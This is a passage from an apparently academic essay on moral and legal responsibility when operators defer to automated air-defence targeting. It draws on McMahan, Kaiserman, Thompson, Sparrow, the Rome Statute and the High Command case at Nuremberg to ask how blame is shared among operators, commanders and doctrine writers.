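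The figures assume that she knows p, which she can't work out in a minute, and that her career matters to her about as much as most people's do to them. An operator who supports a sick parent on her pay, or a conscript from a country where a dishonourable discharge closes off most jobs, has more to lose.

In *Killing in War* (2009), the American philosopher Jeff McMahan examines the excuses of soldiers who fight for an unjust cause. He groups these excuses under duress, ignorance and diminished responsibility, and argues that they usually reduce a soldier's blame without removing it. He holds that the more serious the wrong, the stronger the duress must be to excuse it. He also sets a high standard for ignorance as an excuse, because someone about to kill has a strong reason to check whether the killing is justified.

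The soldiers McMahan discusses have weeks or months to ask whether their war is just, so he can fairly expect more inquiry from them than from an operator who has a minute to decide. Ignorance is therefore a better excuse for an operator who saw nothing odd than for most of those soldiers. McMahan's view of duress applies more directly to operators. Killing two innocent people is among the worst things a person can do, so only a severe threat can excuse it, although an operator is required to resist less when the deaths are unlikely than when they are nearly certain.

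Michael Walzer, whom McMahan criticises, is more lenient about ordinary soldiers' part in an unjust war. But Walzer still holds them responsible for how they fight, which includes a decision to fire at a doubtful track. He and McMahan disagree much less about an operator's responsibility for firing than about her responsibility for taking part in an unjust war.

### Threats that overpower and institutions that set prices

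The Krupp judges required the threat to overpower the will of the accused. A soldier with a pistol at his head may meet this test if he panics, like one version of Frankfurt's Jones, and fires without thinking.

An operator under a deference rule can usually think clearly, compare her options and choose the one that does her the least harm. The military has already set the consequences of each choice, so nobody has to threaten her when she decides.

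A threat can plausibly excuse someone even if it doesn't overpower his will. Erdemović weighed his options, and by his own account he thought about running away but decided against it because of his family. The threat was a plausible excuse because he faced death if he refused. An operator who pleads that refusing would have ruined his career is making the same general kind of plea, but the threat is much less serious.

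The difference still matters. Panic can excuse someone whose options were not so bad, because she was in no condition to see them, but someone who calmly responds to a threatened penalty has to show that it was too much to ask her to bear. An institution's penalties are also easier to change, because an armed force can stop marking crews down for overrides long before the next alarm, whereas nobody at Pilica could have negotiated with the man giving the orders.

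Judge Paul Hebert, dissenting in the trial of managers of the chemical firm IG Farben, warned against allowing a defense of necessity. According to Heller, he thought it would license war crimes on the broadest scale, because a government would only have to issue compulsory regulations and back them with terror. A headquarters could similarly protect all its operators from blame by making the penalty for an override severe enough.

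Hebert's worry is a good reason to refuse a complete legal defence when the person knows that the act is criminal, but it is less persuasive as a reason for moral blame. If the threatened penalty really was too much for a decent person to accept, blaming the operator does not reduce it. The better remedy is to pursue whoever set the penalty.

### Obeying orders and the feeling of control

Operators might argue that obedience weakens their control even without a threat. The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar and her colleagues have tested a similar idea in experiments that measure the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an outcome through one's own action.

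In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016), Caspar, Christensen and colleagues tested volunteers in pairs. One volunteer could earn money by pressing a key that took money from the other or gave them a painful electric shock. In some rounds the volunteer chose freely whether to cause harm, and in others an experimenter gave the order. A tone sounded a fraction of a second after each key press, and the volunteer estimated the delay. People usually judge this delay to be shorter when they act voluntarily than when somebody else moves their finger, so researchers use the estimate as an indirect measure of the sense of agency.

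Volunteers judged the delay between pressing a key and hearing a tone to be longer when they followed orders than when they freely chose to inflict the same harm. In a second experiment, scalp recordings showed a weaker brain response to the tone after ordered actions. Caspar and colleagues concluded that people who obey orders may experience their actions as more like passive movements.

In a follow-up, *The Effect of Military Training on the Sense of Agency and Outcome Processing* (2020), Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues compared junior cadets, senior cadets and privates. In both of its studies, participants again gave shocks for money, sometimes by choice and sometimes on orders. Working in a strict hierarchy appeared to go with a weaker sense of agency and a weaker brain response to the outcome, even when participants chose freely. Both were stronger in trained officers. The studies compared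 different people at one time, so they can't show that training caused the differences, and people who become officers may differ from privates before they join.

If the pattern is real, drilled operators may feel less involved in a launch than outsiders imagine, and an operator who says afterwards that it did not feel like her decision may be telling the truth. But that feeling does not by itself excuse her, just as a practised driver is still responsible for how he brakes even if he hardly feels himself decide to. The volunteers who judged the delay to be longer had still understood the order and pressed the key on purpose.

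An excuse would need evidence that obedience had damaged the abilities that responsibility depends on, such as noticing that an act is wrong and stopping. Delay estimates do not measure these abilities. Simulator trials would come closer if they compared how often operators hold fire with and without an order to defer. Even then, a general finding that orders weaken control could not excuse everyone who obeys, because it would also excuse the soldiers who shot civilians at My Lai.

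The feeling may matter indirectly, because an operator who feels that the launch is the system's or the headquarters' doing may look less carefully at the track. A force that knows this and drills obedience anyway makes mistakes more likely, and the operator's failure to notice something becomes more understandable.

### Comparing the three excuses

| | Duress | Superior orders | No reasonable alternative |
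|---|---|---|---|
| Source of pressure | A threat, or in some systems dangerous circumstances | A command from someone with authority | Anything that removes the other options or makes them too costly |
| Required threshold | In law, imminent death or serious bodily harm | An order that the accused did not know was unlawful and that was not obviously so | No option that others could fairly expect the person to take |
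| Effect on blame | Can remove it, though many courts only reduce the sentence for killing the innocent | Can lead to acquittal, but excuses morally only as far as trust in the order was reasonable | Removes or reduces it, depending on how good the options were |
| Who else may be answerable | Whoever made the threat | Whoever gave the order | Whoever removed the options or set their price |

The lack of a reasonable alternative fits a deference rule better than duress or superior orders does. Duress applies only if somebody enforces the rule with violence, and such enforcement is rare in the forces that run these systems. Superior orders covers an explicit rule to engage, but not an unwritten habit of agreeing with the machine. It also depends on whether the order looked lawful, while the operator's difficulty may have been that she had never practised refusing. The lack of a reasonable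 alternative can include the missing practice, the court-martial and the stalled career, each given its due weight.

Its disadvantage is that criminal courts have no general defence of this kind, so an operator with a good moral excuse may have to rely on a mistake of fact, a prosecutor's discretion or a lighter sentence.

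## Whether moral blame moves to those who issued the doctrine

If the operator at the airfield has a good excuse, people will ask next whether to blame the commander who told her to engage whatever the system labels hostile. They might take one of three views. On the transfer view, whatever blame she escapes goes to him. On the addition view, both can be fully to blame, and blaming one doesn't reduce the other's blame. On the disappearance view, so many people and machines contributed to the deaths that nobody deserves blame for them. Her lawyer would probably argue for the transfer view, while commanders at headquarters who want the matter closed would prefer the disappearance view.

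### Blame is not a pie

The transfer view assumes that responsibility for an outcome is a fixed quantity, so more for one person leaves less for everyone else. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman calls this assumption the "pie fallacy". Kaiserman holds that a person's responsibility depends only on facts about that person, the outcome and the connection between them. These include how much the person's action contributed, whether they were responding to reasons when they acted, and what they could have foreseen.

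In one of his examples, an assassin shoots a man dead. In a variant, a second assassin fires at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed the man. The first assassin did exactly what he did before, and nobody would consider him only half responsible for the murder because someone else also fired. He can be fully responsible even though the second assassin is responsible too.

Other people's actions can still reduce someone's responsibility. If it took both bullets to kill the victim, each assassin only contributed to the death, and Kaiserman thinks each is less responsible than a lone killer would be. But the same would be true if the second gun had fallen off a shelf and gone off by accident, because an assassin's responsibility depends on how much his own shot contributed to the death, whether or not anyone else is guilty.

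The transfer view also fails in the airfield case, because blame can leave one person without reaching another, and it can fall on both. If lightning had disabled the hold-fire control, the operator would have the same excuse for the launch as if a commander had disconnected it, but no commander would be to blame. Now suppose that the commander threatens a court-martial for any override, but the eager operator is at the console and fires because he wants to. The commander did just as wrong in making the threat, and the operator has no excuse, so both are to blame.

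Blame can seem to transfer from the operator to the commander because the same fact often affects both. A threatened court-martial helps to excuse the operator, and making the threat is what the commander did wrong. A harsher threat therefore reduces her blame and increases his, but no blame passes between them. Kaiserman adds that if one person leaves another no reasonable alternative, we usually treat the first person's act as sufficient for the harm. For example, a reckless driver is fully responsible when a passenger jumps out in fear for his life and breaks his leg. An operator who faces a long prison sentence for holding fire is somewhat like that passenger. If she risked only a slower promotion, her own choice would contribute more to the harm.

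Compensation really can have a fixed total, because the payments are supposed to add up to what the victims lost. If the state pays the aircrew's families in full, the operator owes them no money. That may be one reason people try to divide blame in the same way.

Kaiserman writes about responsibility for outcomes, which he separates from blame. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from ten people towards one is responsible for a death but may deserve praise. So the operator's excuse does not establish that her commander is blameworthy.

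### The case against the issuing commander

A critic of the commander could argue as follows:

1. The commander knew, or should have known, how the system fails.
2. He took away the operators' override or made it too costly to use.
3. He could have done otherwise at a cost that was fair to ask of him.
4. The harm was of the kind that made the rule risky.
5. Therefore, he is to blame for the harm.

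The commander could be to blame even though he was not an engineer and no test report could have told him that an aircraft with broken reply equipment would come in to land on a particular night. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, points out that some patterns of fault are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them and take precautions, even without foreseeing which subordinate will make which mistake. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, takes a stricter view, arguing that nobody may ethically or legally employ a system that they can't reliably understand in the setting where it will operate. On that view, a commander who doesn't know how a system fails should not use it, and his ignorance is a poor excuse afterwards.

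The standard can also be too easy to meet. Every commander knows that weapons sometimes hit the wrong thing, and if that were enough, the premise would be true of anyone who ever fielded a weapon. To blame him for these deaths, a critic should show that he could have known something closer to the actual fault, such as a tendency of the software to mistake landing aircraft for missiles. (The law of command responsibility also asks what a superior should have known, though about subordinates' crimes.)

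The commander who issued the rule may say that the hold-fire button worked and the operator chose not to press it. Lawyers have long thought that a later person's free choice can reduce the responsibility of someone who acted earlier. Kaiserman discusses a bomber whose fuse fizzles out. Another enemy of the victim happens to walk past and relights it. The bomber is less responsible than if his own fuse had burned down, but his responsibility would be reduced just as much if lightning had relit it. It is reduced because something abnormal had to happen before the bomb could go off. An operator's obedience to the rule is hardly abnormal, since the rule was meant to produce it.

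The commander who issued the rule has a better defence if somebody else penalized crews for overriding the system. Crews may have learned from promotion boards and past inquiries, long before he took command, that they should never refuse. He can still be at fault for issuing the rule to people he knew would not feel able to depart from it, but that is less serious than threatening them himself.

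Officials who took part in a bad policy often plead that somebody else would have done the same if they had refused, an excuse Thompson (2017) examines in *Designing Responsibility*. The excuse is as weak for an officer who issued the doctrine as it was for an operator whose neighbouring battery would have fired anyway. Nearly everyone in a hierarchy can point to a replacement, so if the excuse worked for one officer, it would work for almost all of them.

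The officer who issued the doctrine usually had milder options than refusing to issue it. He could have warned crews about the fault, told them to wait 30 seconds when waiting was safe, or let them hold fire when specific evidence contradicted the system. He also had weeks to think, while the operator had a minute. Both can appeal to the reasonable-alternatives condition, but the officer will find it much harder to satisfy.

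Suppose the operator fires as the rule requires, but the missile's motor fails and the missile lands on a house, killing people. The deaths follow from obeying the rule, but an operator with complete freedom to override would have been no better at preventing them. Deference is risky because it can lead operators to shoot down mislabelled friendly aircraft, and that danger played no part in this accident.

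The commander might still complain of bad luck. A colleague may have issued the same rule at another airfield and escaped blame because no aircraft there ever lost its reply equipment. This is a fair complaint about how armed forces treat near misses, since both men took the same risk and deserve criticism for it. Philosophers disagree about whether the commander whose rule led to two deaths deserves more blame, but his colleague's good luck doesn't make his own decision any better.

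Even if all four premises are true, the argument needs a fifth: that the commander was wrong to issue the rule. He might have known exactly how often the system fails, forbidden overrides, had other options, and then seen the accident he expected, even though the rule was the best one available.

### Three commanders at the airfield

In the first version of the airfield case, a test team sends the commander a report warning that the software can mistake landing aircraft for missiles when they do not answer the electronic challenge. It made this mistake in nine of 60 trials. The commander is busy with a deployment and does not read the report. He reissues the rule unchanged, although friendly aircraft land at the field every night.

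This commander is plainly to blame. A one-page notice to the crews would have taken him almost no effort, and the operator would have learned from it that a slow, steady descent was a sign of a known fault. His silence also gives her a better excuse, much as the Army's failure to pass on its test results did for the Patriot crews of 2003. But if she was nearly certain that the aircraft was friendly, she did not need the notice. In that case both can be fully to blame, which is consistent with the addition view.

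A more careful commander compares the likely deaths under different rules and finds, as in the earlier example, that always deferring to the system leads to fewer deaths than letting operators override it freely. If those were his only choices, he was right to forbid overrides, though he could foresee that some friendly crews would die. Filler notes that refusing a tool that would reduce harm can itself be wrong. When the two aircrew die, the commander has done nothing wrong, and an operator with only a weak doubt was right to follow his rule. Nobody is to blame, just as nobody is to blame when a hospital chooses the best treatment and the patient still dies.

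However, the narrow rule in that example, which let operators hold fire on specific evidence, did better still. If the commander could have given his crews the flight plans they needed for that rule, his own rule led to ten avoidable deaths in every 1,000 recommendations. Saying that his rule saved lives is then a poor defence, because it compares the rule only with a worse one. Leaving a rule in force is also a decision, and a rule that made sense during missile raids may become indefensible once the raids stop and transport aircraft start arriving every hour.

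The last commander only passed on a directive from a higher headquarters, which told every battery to engage whatever the system labels hostile. Like the operator, he can plead that he had no reasonable alternative, but he had more time than she did and better access to the people who could change the directive. Without disobeying it, he could have asked for an exception on nights when friendly aircraft were due, or given the crew their arrival times. If he did nothing, he is to blame for that, even though he could not have repealed the rule.

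Suppose he did ask headquarters to change the rule, but it refused and would have replaced him with someone more compliant if he had resisted further. He then has a strong excuse. The officers at headquarters were already at fault if they had issued a bad rule without checking it, so their blame did not pass up from him. His request put them further at fault because they kept the rule after he had explained the danger.

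An inquiry can ask the same questions about those officers. A minister may have insisted that no missile must ever get through, or paid for launchers but not simulators. The search may end with one person, with several, or with someone who had a good justification. Tracing blame upward does not clear the people lower down, so a battery commander who said nothing is still to blame for his silence, whatever the minister did.

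### Doctrine that nobody quite wrote

In the airfield case, one commander or headquarters issued the rule, but real doctrine often comes from committees whose members change over many years. The political theorist Dennis Thompson calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he rejects the two usual solutions, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole. He prefers to ask whether each person helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted freely.

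It can be hard to blame particular people for a doctrine. Thompson writes that the people who knew about a defect may have lacked the power to fix it, while those with the power may not have known, though often they should have. For example, a working group might draft a deference rule when missile raids are the main threat. Six years later, a test officer with no say over doctrine might record that the software confuses landing aircraft with missiles. Another command might cut crews' simulator hours, and a newly appointed general might then sign the revised 400-page manual in an afternoon. If the system later shot down a landing aircraft, each of them could sincerely name someone better placed to prevent the deaths.

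Thompson advises describing the failure more narrowly. "Who killed the aircrew?" may have no good answer, but an inquiry can find out who received the test officer's note, who decided that crews did not need to see it, and whether the general asked what had changed since the first edition. He criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for deliberately avoiding individual blame. The commission cited a "failure of imagination" and wrote that information "was not shared", without identifying who had failed to share it. Officials who wanted to prevent a repeat could not tell from the report whose job needed to change.

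Each person should then face a standard that fits their position. According to a review of his book *Restoring Responsibility*, Thompson places most of the responsibility on the people who design institutions, and judges low-level officials by what an average official could have accomplished in the circumstances. An average test officer can't rewrite the manual, but he can send a clear warning and follow it up. He may therefore deserve blame for a vague warning but not for the rule.

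This history is mostly a case of what Braham and van Hees call fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of an outcome. They contrast it with a responsibility void, in which several people's actions together produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. A void is possible here if everyone did as much as anyone could fairly ask of them, but an inquiry has to establish this for each person and can't infer it from the number of people involved.

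*Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) recommends holding the whole system of people and machines accountable, because mistakes with autonomous weapons will probably come from a series of linked errors. This is good advice if it leads investigators to question more people, but not if it leads them to blame "the system", because a system, like an organisation, can't explain itself to bereaved families.

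Thompson concedes that even after an inquiry has blamed everyone it fairly can, the harm may exceed the "collective sum" of what they did. Kaiserman would presumably object that there is no total that the blame must add up to. Thompson's point does not depend on such a total, because a dozen lapses that each deserve only a mild rebuke may together cause a terrible outcome.

He proposes that an organisation appoint particular people to oversee its structure and either correct its defects or recommend corrections, so that everyone knows whom to blame next time. He admits the irony of solving a problem of many hands by adding more of them. For a deference rule, one named officer might receive every test report and override record, and have to renew or withdraw the rule each year. The officer could become another of Elish's crumple zones, a few ranks above the operator. To avoid that, the officer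 would need the authority to suspend the rule, not just to report problems with it.

### Rules that protect the people who issue them

The people behind the rule, described so far as careless or constrained, may also want a rule that protects them. In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood describes how officials try to avoid blame by managing how events look, handing risky work to others, and choosing policies that are hard to attack. One such policy is to replace discretion with fixed rules, so that when something goes wrong, officials can say that everybody followed the procedure.

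A deference rule can protect headquarters from blame. If an operator follows a wrong recommendation, headquarters can blame the software, and if she wrongly overrides a correct one, it can blame her for disobeying. A correct override is awkward for headquarters because it shows that following the rule would have killed somebody. Petrov gave much the same explanation for never receiving his reward.

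Hood's account is about officials in general and is not evidence that any armed force adopted a deference rule to avoid blame. A fixed rule can also save lives, and it can protect a junior operator from blame for a judgement that nobody trained her to make. Even a commander who adopts a rule only to protect himself may choose the best one.

His motive still affects how much blame he deserves when the rule is bad, and an inquiry can look for signs of it. A headquarters that cares about lives will compare the likely deaths under different rules and reconsider its choice when test results arrive. One that wants protection from blame has little reason to do either. It may also keep careful logs of what operators do but very poor records of its own decisions. Filler argues that an audit trail supplies the evidence needed to hold a commander to account rather than absolving him. It can do so only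 if it goes back to the decision to issue the rule.

### Sparrow and the chain of command

The best-known argument for the disappearance view, in Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), is about machines more than committees. Sparrow argues that a just war requires somebody who can fairly answer for each death. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks who could be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets, and they can't predict what a machine will do once it learns from experience. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer in a way that matters morally. Blaming the officer who sent it into action would be unfair if the aircraft really chose its own targets, because he did not control what it did.

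Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but too immature to be responsible for what they do. The comparison may help his opponents. Most people think a man who arms children is among the worst offenders in any war, partly because he has given weapons to people who can't be held responsible for using them. Sparrow could reply that the man is to blame for arming the children but not for each killing they commit.

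Most of the systems that operators now supervise are simpler than Sparrow's aircraft. He accepts that commanders can answer for existing weapons, as they do for long-range artillery, because whoever decides to fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. But he sees a version of the problem wherever people depend on a machine's judgement. He asks whether we can still hold a fighter pilot responsible when the software that identifies hostile aircraft is wrong. The operator at the airfield is in nearly the same position as that pilot.

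Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that the military hierarchy already solves the problem by dividing decisions among levels and limiting the freedom of each. Responsibility for a weapon working within that hierarchy therefore belongs, in this account, to its creators and its civilian and military superiors. This is a good guide to whom an inquiry should question. But Sparrow's complaint is about fairness, and an army can unfairly assign responsibility to an officer who had no control over what happened.

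The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich says a commander controls an outcome if he can give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not occur if he didn't give the order. A commander who sends an autonomous drone to patrol a region does not control whether it bombs a particular column of soldiers, because in a similar situation it might have bombed something else or nothing. But he does control whether it goes out and may bomb somebody, so he controls the risk. Himmelreich compares him to a killer who starts a machine that picks one of two victims at random. Nobody would accept the killer's lack of control over which victim dies as an excuse.

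Even if a commander seems to control only whether a drone takes off, and not whether it bombs anything, that limited control may be enough for blame, depending on how large and how foreseeable the risk is. Suppose that 2 per cent of a system's recommendations mark friendly aircraft as targets. An operator who accepts one recommendation has a 1 in 50 chance of firing at a friendly crew, and she can reasonably believe that she won't. A commander whose rule covers 50 recommendations should expect one such mistake on average, and the chance of at least one is about 64 per cent if the errors are independent. He can foresee that a mistake is likely, even though he can't know which aircraft it will involve.

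Himmelreich concludes only that the commander is answerable, meaning that others may demand an explanation of why he took the risk. Whether the commander is also to blame depends on what evidence he had and whether he was negligent or reckless. In another of Himmelreich's examples, a mountain rescue commander orders an attempt that everyone knows is dangerous, and both the climber and a ranger die. That commander may have chosen well, but he still has to answer for the choice.

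This seems the best reply to Sparrow, who says that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and why that person acted. An answerable commander can tell them, even when nobody deserves punishment. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question about such weapons. They may be right that it isn't crucial to whether armies should be allowed to use them, but relatives would still be owed an explanation.

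Sparrow's argument is also weaker when applied to a commander who issued the doctrine than to an officer who only deploys a machine. It depends on the machine's own choice coming between the officer's order and the deaths. The issuing commander also stopped the operator from catching the machine's mistakes. The machine had no part in that decision, and the commander could predict its effect without knowing how the software would behave on a given night.

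Cases in which nobody is punished are much more common than cases in which nobody is to blame. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Two senior commanders recommended punishing no one, and the Secretary of Defense agreed. Their decision shows how the institution treated its members, but not whether any of them had a reasonable alternative.

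### What an excused operator still owes

Even an operator with a complete excuse owes investigators an honest account of what she saw, including the odd descent and her own doubt, because the next crew may face the same fault and she may be the only person who noticed it. If the aircrew's families want to hear from her, she probably owes them an explanation too, and she can say she is sorry without admitting guilt. Regret is appropriate, as it was for Williams's lorry driver, but she has no duty to punish herself or to accept blame that belongs to nobody or to her commander. The armed force has to make it safe for her to speak openly. If it uses what she says to prosecute her, other operators will learn to keep quiet about their doubts, and the commander will lose the best evidence he could get that his rule is dangerous.

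## Legal liability of commanders and doctrine writers

A commander may deserve blame for a deference rule that got people killed, but a court can convict him only of an offence defined in law. A war-crimes charge is unlikely in the original airfield case, because the dead are friendly aircrew. Suppose instead that the track is an airliner with 90 people aboard and broken reply equipment. The operator follows the deference rule and fires. Her commander had reissued the rule without reading the test report.

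### Four routes to the commander

Ordering a crime is the most obvious charge. Article 25(3)(b) of the *Rome Statute* covers anyone who "orders, solicits or induces" a crime that then occurs or is attempted. A prosecutor could easily show that the commander had authority over the operator and that his instruction led to the launch. But the charge also requires that he knew carrying out the order would lead to the crime in the ordinary course of events. It fails because he thought he was ordering attacks on missiles.

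Article 25(3)(a) covers a person who commits a crime through another person, whether or not that person is criminally responsible. It suits cases where the operator is innocent. If the commander knew that the track was an airliner, wanted it destroyed and relied on the crew to trust the label, he would be guilty even if the operator sincerely believed the track was a missile. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, give the example of a commander who controls the will of the person committing the crime. A strict deference rule comes fairly close to that kind of control. But the commander must still have criminal intent, which a careless commander lacks.

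Under the text published by the International Criminal Court, a person is liable for aiding a crime only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A separate clause covers contributions to a crime by a group with a common purpose, but the contributor must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or know that the group intends the crime. A battery crew trying to stop missiles has no such intention, so a contributor cannot know of one.

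Command responsibility, in Article 28, makes commanders liable for what they fail to do. The prosecutor must prove all of the following:

1. Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime within the Court's jurisdiction.
2. He knew, or should have known, that they were committing it or about to.
3. He failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to report it for investigation.
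4. The crime resulted from his failure to control his forces properly.

A prosecutor can prove that a commander "should have known" much more easily than intent. If the operator had committed a crime, the commander's failure to read a relevant test report might well meet that standard.

Command responsibility rarely reaches the people who write doctrine. Alessandra Spadaro, a lawyer at Utrecht University, explains in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that effective control means the material ability to prevent or punish crimes. Signs of this control include the power to issue orders, discipline soldiers and withdraw units from the fighting. A major at a doctrine centre who drafted the manual five years ago has none of these powers over the battery.

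| Route | What the prosecutor must prove about the commander | Can it survive an operator's honest mistake? | Where it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Authority, an instruction, and awareness that a crime will follow | Doubtful | He expected attacks on real threats |
| Acting through another person | Control over the crime, and his own intent and knowledge | Yes | He had no criminal intent |
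| Aiding or contributing | A purpose of helping the crime, or knowledge of a group's criminal intention | No | The crew had no criminal purpose |
| Command responsibility | Effective control, actual or expected knowledge, and a failure to act | No, on the usual reading | The operator committed no crime |

### When the operator is innocent

An operator who honestly mistakes an airliner for a missile lacks the intent that a war crime requires, and such a mistake is a defence under Article 32 of the Rome Statute. Her commander therefore can't be guilty of failing to prevent a crime, because the operator has committed none.

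Not every defence for the operator protects her commander in this way. Spadaro reports the scholar Chantal Meloni's view that a subordinate's justification also clears the superior, while a subordinate's excuse does not. If somebody forced the operator at gunpoint to destroy what she knew was an airliner, duress might excuse her, but a crime would still have taken place, and a commander who could have prevented it might be liable. A moral philosopher might also call the operator's honest mistake an excuse, but in criminal law the mistake means that an element of the crime is missing.

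Command responsibility can perversely protect a commander who reads the test report and withholds it from his crews. If he shows it to them, an operator who then fires at a slowly descending track has been warned, so a prosecutor has a better chance of proving that she knew what she was doing. If he withholds it, she stays ignorant and innocent, and command responsibility doesn't apply because she has committed no crime. The more a deference rule makes operators trust the system, the safer its author is from this charge.

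Spadaro partly answers this by separating the first malfunction from later ones. The first time a system causes an unlawful attack, its operator probably lacks the required intent, so neither she nor her superior is liable. After that, both are on notice. The superior may have to stand the system down until somebody fixes it, and could be liable for failing to prevent later crimes. But a later attack is a crime only if its operator has the required intent. If headquarters learns of the first malfunction but doesn't tell other operators, the second operator will probably lack that intent too.

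Additional Protocol I, the first treaty to set out the doctrine, also covers breaches that are not crimes. Article 87 requires commanders to make sure their forces know their obligations, and to prevent breaches. Under Article 86(2), a subordinate's breach of the Geneva Conventions or the Protocol does not absolve superiors of "penal or disciplinary responsibility" if they had information that should have alerted them and did not take all feasible measures. A failure to take feasible precautions can breach the Protocol without being a crime, so a state could discipline the commander over the airliner even if it had no grounds to prosecute anybody.

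### When the rule was only careless

The second obstacle is the commander's state of mind. For most crimes, Article 30 requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events, which the Court's appeal judges read as virtual certainty. Recklessness, meaning knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is generally not enough. Negligence, meaning failure to notice a risk one should have noticed, falls even further short.

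The commander at the airfield did not know what was in the report. Even if he had read it, he would have learned from the nine errors in 60 trials that a mistake was possible on any given night, not that one was virtually certain.

A prosecutor might try adding up the risk across many recommendations, using the 2 per cent error rate from the earlier example. If the rule covers 300 recommendations and the errors concern civilian aircraft, the chance of at least one such error is 99.8 per cent, which most people would call a virtual certainty. The argument is even stronger against a commander who approved Lavender's lists believing, as the Israeli officers described, that one name in ten was wrong.

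A commander who approves a target list knowing that it contains some civilians probably isn't guilty of attacking civilians, because that crime requires intentionally directing an attack against them. An artillery commander also knows that some shells in a long campaign will land in the wrong place, but this doesn't show that he is aiming at the houses they hit. The comparison weakens as the error rate rises. A commander who would approve a list however many civilians were on it is no longer really aiming at militants, and a court could infer intent from that indifference, but intent is much harder to infer from an error rate of one in a thousand.

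Other courts can apply lower standards. Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", and the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol reads that word to include recklessness. A national court following this reading could convict a commander who knew about the fault, understood the danger and kept the rule anyway. The commander who never opened the report was only negligent, so he would be acquitted there too.

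### The High Command case

The closest precedent for liability for standing instructions is *United States v. von Leeb*, which an American tribunal at Nuremberg decided in October 1948. According to Harvard Law School's *NMT Case 12*, prosecutors charged fourteen senior German officers, one of whom killed himself during the trial. The judges acquitted two and sentenced the other eleven to terms from three years to life (Citizendium, *High Command Case (NMT)*).

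Much of the High Command case concerned written orders. The Commissar Order required troops to kill captured Soviet political officers. The Barbarossa Jurisdiction Order removed Soviet civilians from the jurisdiction of courts-martial and let officers in the field decide whom to shoot. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The German High Command Trial* (1949) reproduces the tribunal's reasoning on who should be held responsible for such orders.

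The judges allowed a field commander who passed on orders from above to presume that somebody had checked their legality. He was not liable for "a mere error in judgment as to disputable legal questions". To convict him, a court had to find that the order was criminal on its face or that he knew it was criminal.

Staff officers argued that only their commanders were responsible. The judges disagreed, because somebody has to turn a leader's idea into a properly written order before troops can carry it out. If the idea is criminal, they held, the officer who drafts the order commits a crime. They noted that several defendants had boasted of softening their superiors' wishes in the interests of legality, which showed that these men were more than "mere transcribers of orders". Rudolf Lehmann, a lawyer who ran the High Command's legal department and helped draft the Barbarossa order, received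 seven years for writing military instructions rather than for commanding troops.

But the tribunal did not hold a chief of staff liable for crimes by units he had no authority over if he had no part in a criminal order. He could only bring such crimes to his general's attention.

The passage on safeguards is the most useful against a deference rule. The judges thought parts of the Barbarossa order were open to interpretation and did not expect field commanders to grasp every fine point of law. But they held commanders liable for passing on, without proper safeguards, an order that "could, and from its terms would, be illegally applied". The order left senior commanders room to protect civilians in their own areas, and none of the defendants used it. A commander does something similar if he passes on a rule to engage every track labelled hostile and does not add an exception for airliners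 when he has the authority to.

How closely a deference rule resembles the German directives of the Second World War depends partly on how likely it is to lead to unlawful killing. The Barbarossa order invited junior officers to shoot people on suspicion, so it was bound to be misused. A deference rule leads to unlawful killing only when the system is wrong, which may be very rare if the system is good. The German directives also named categories of victims, such as commissars and commandos, whereas the people unlawfully killed under a deference rule are usually people its writer wanted to spare. The soldiers who carried out the Barbarossa order knew they were shooting prisoners and villagers, so their superiors could not claim that the person who fired was innocent, as a commander might when an operator defers to a weapon system.

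Lavender raises a closer comparison. The tribunal found that units had routinely executed "partisan suspects", and called it monstrous that the accuser's state of mind should decide whether a person lived. A rule that lets a high score suffice to kill a man, without any real review of the evidence, shares some of that fault. But the Germans already held their victims, who were entitled to a fair hearing, whereas the law lets armed forces attack an enemy fighter without one, provided they have done what is feasible to verify who he is. If the officers' account is right, the rule for Lavender did away with much of that verification.

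The case also shows that a court can do little about a harsh rule that is lawful. Wilhelm von Leeb had approved orders to fire artillery at civilians trying to leave besieged Leningrad, so that the infantry would not have to shoot them. The judges found that the law of sieges at the time allowed this. They wrote that they might wish the law were otherwise, but did not convict him on that charge.

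A modern prosecutor would have a narrower legal basis for charges than the American prosecutors had. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Trial of Wilhelm von Leeb and Thirteen Others* (1949) records that Control Council Law No. 10, the occupation law they applied, reached anyone who took "a consenting part" in a crime or was connected with plans involving it. The Rome Statute has no category that broad. Even under the older law, the tribunal required a "personal dereliction". A commander who failed to supervise his troops was guilty only if his neglect amounted to "a wanton, immoral disregard" of what they were doing. Leaving a report unread during a busy deployment probably would not meet that standard, but reading it and hiding it from the crews might.

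### Treating the machine as a subordinate or an accomplice

Several legal scholars have tried to hold commanders liable by changing the machine's legal role. Scharf and Bazzy (2026) make two proposals in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, which deals mainly with Lavender and with Gospel, an Israeli system that recommends buildings to attack.

One proposal is to treat automated weapon systems as "digital subordinates". A commander would have to ensure that developers had designed and tested the system properly, just as commanders must train soldiers. The commander would be liable if he should have known that the system would cause violations. Only humans could be punished. Scharf and Bazzy would extend the term "commander" to operators, procurement officers and developers, because they all influence what the system does.

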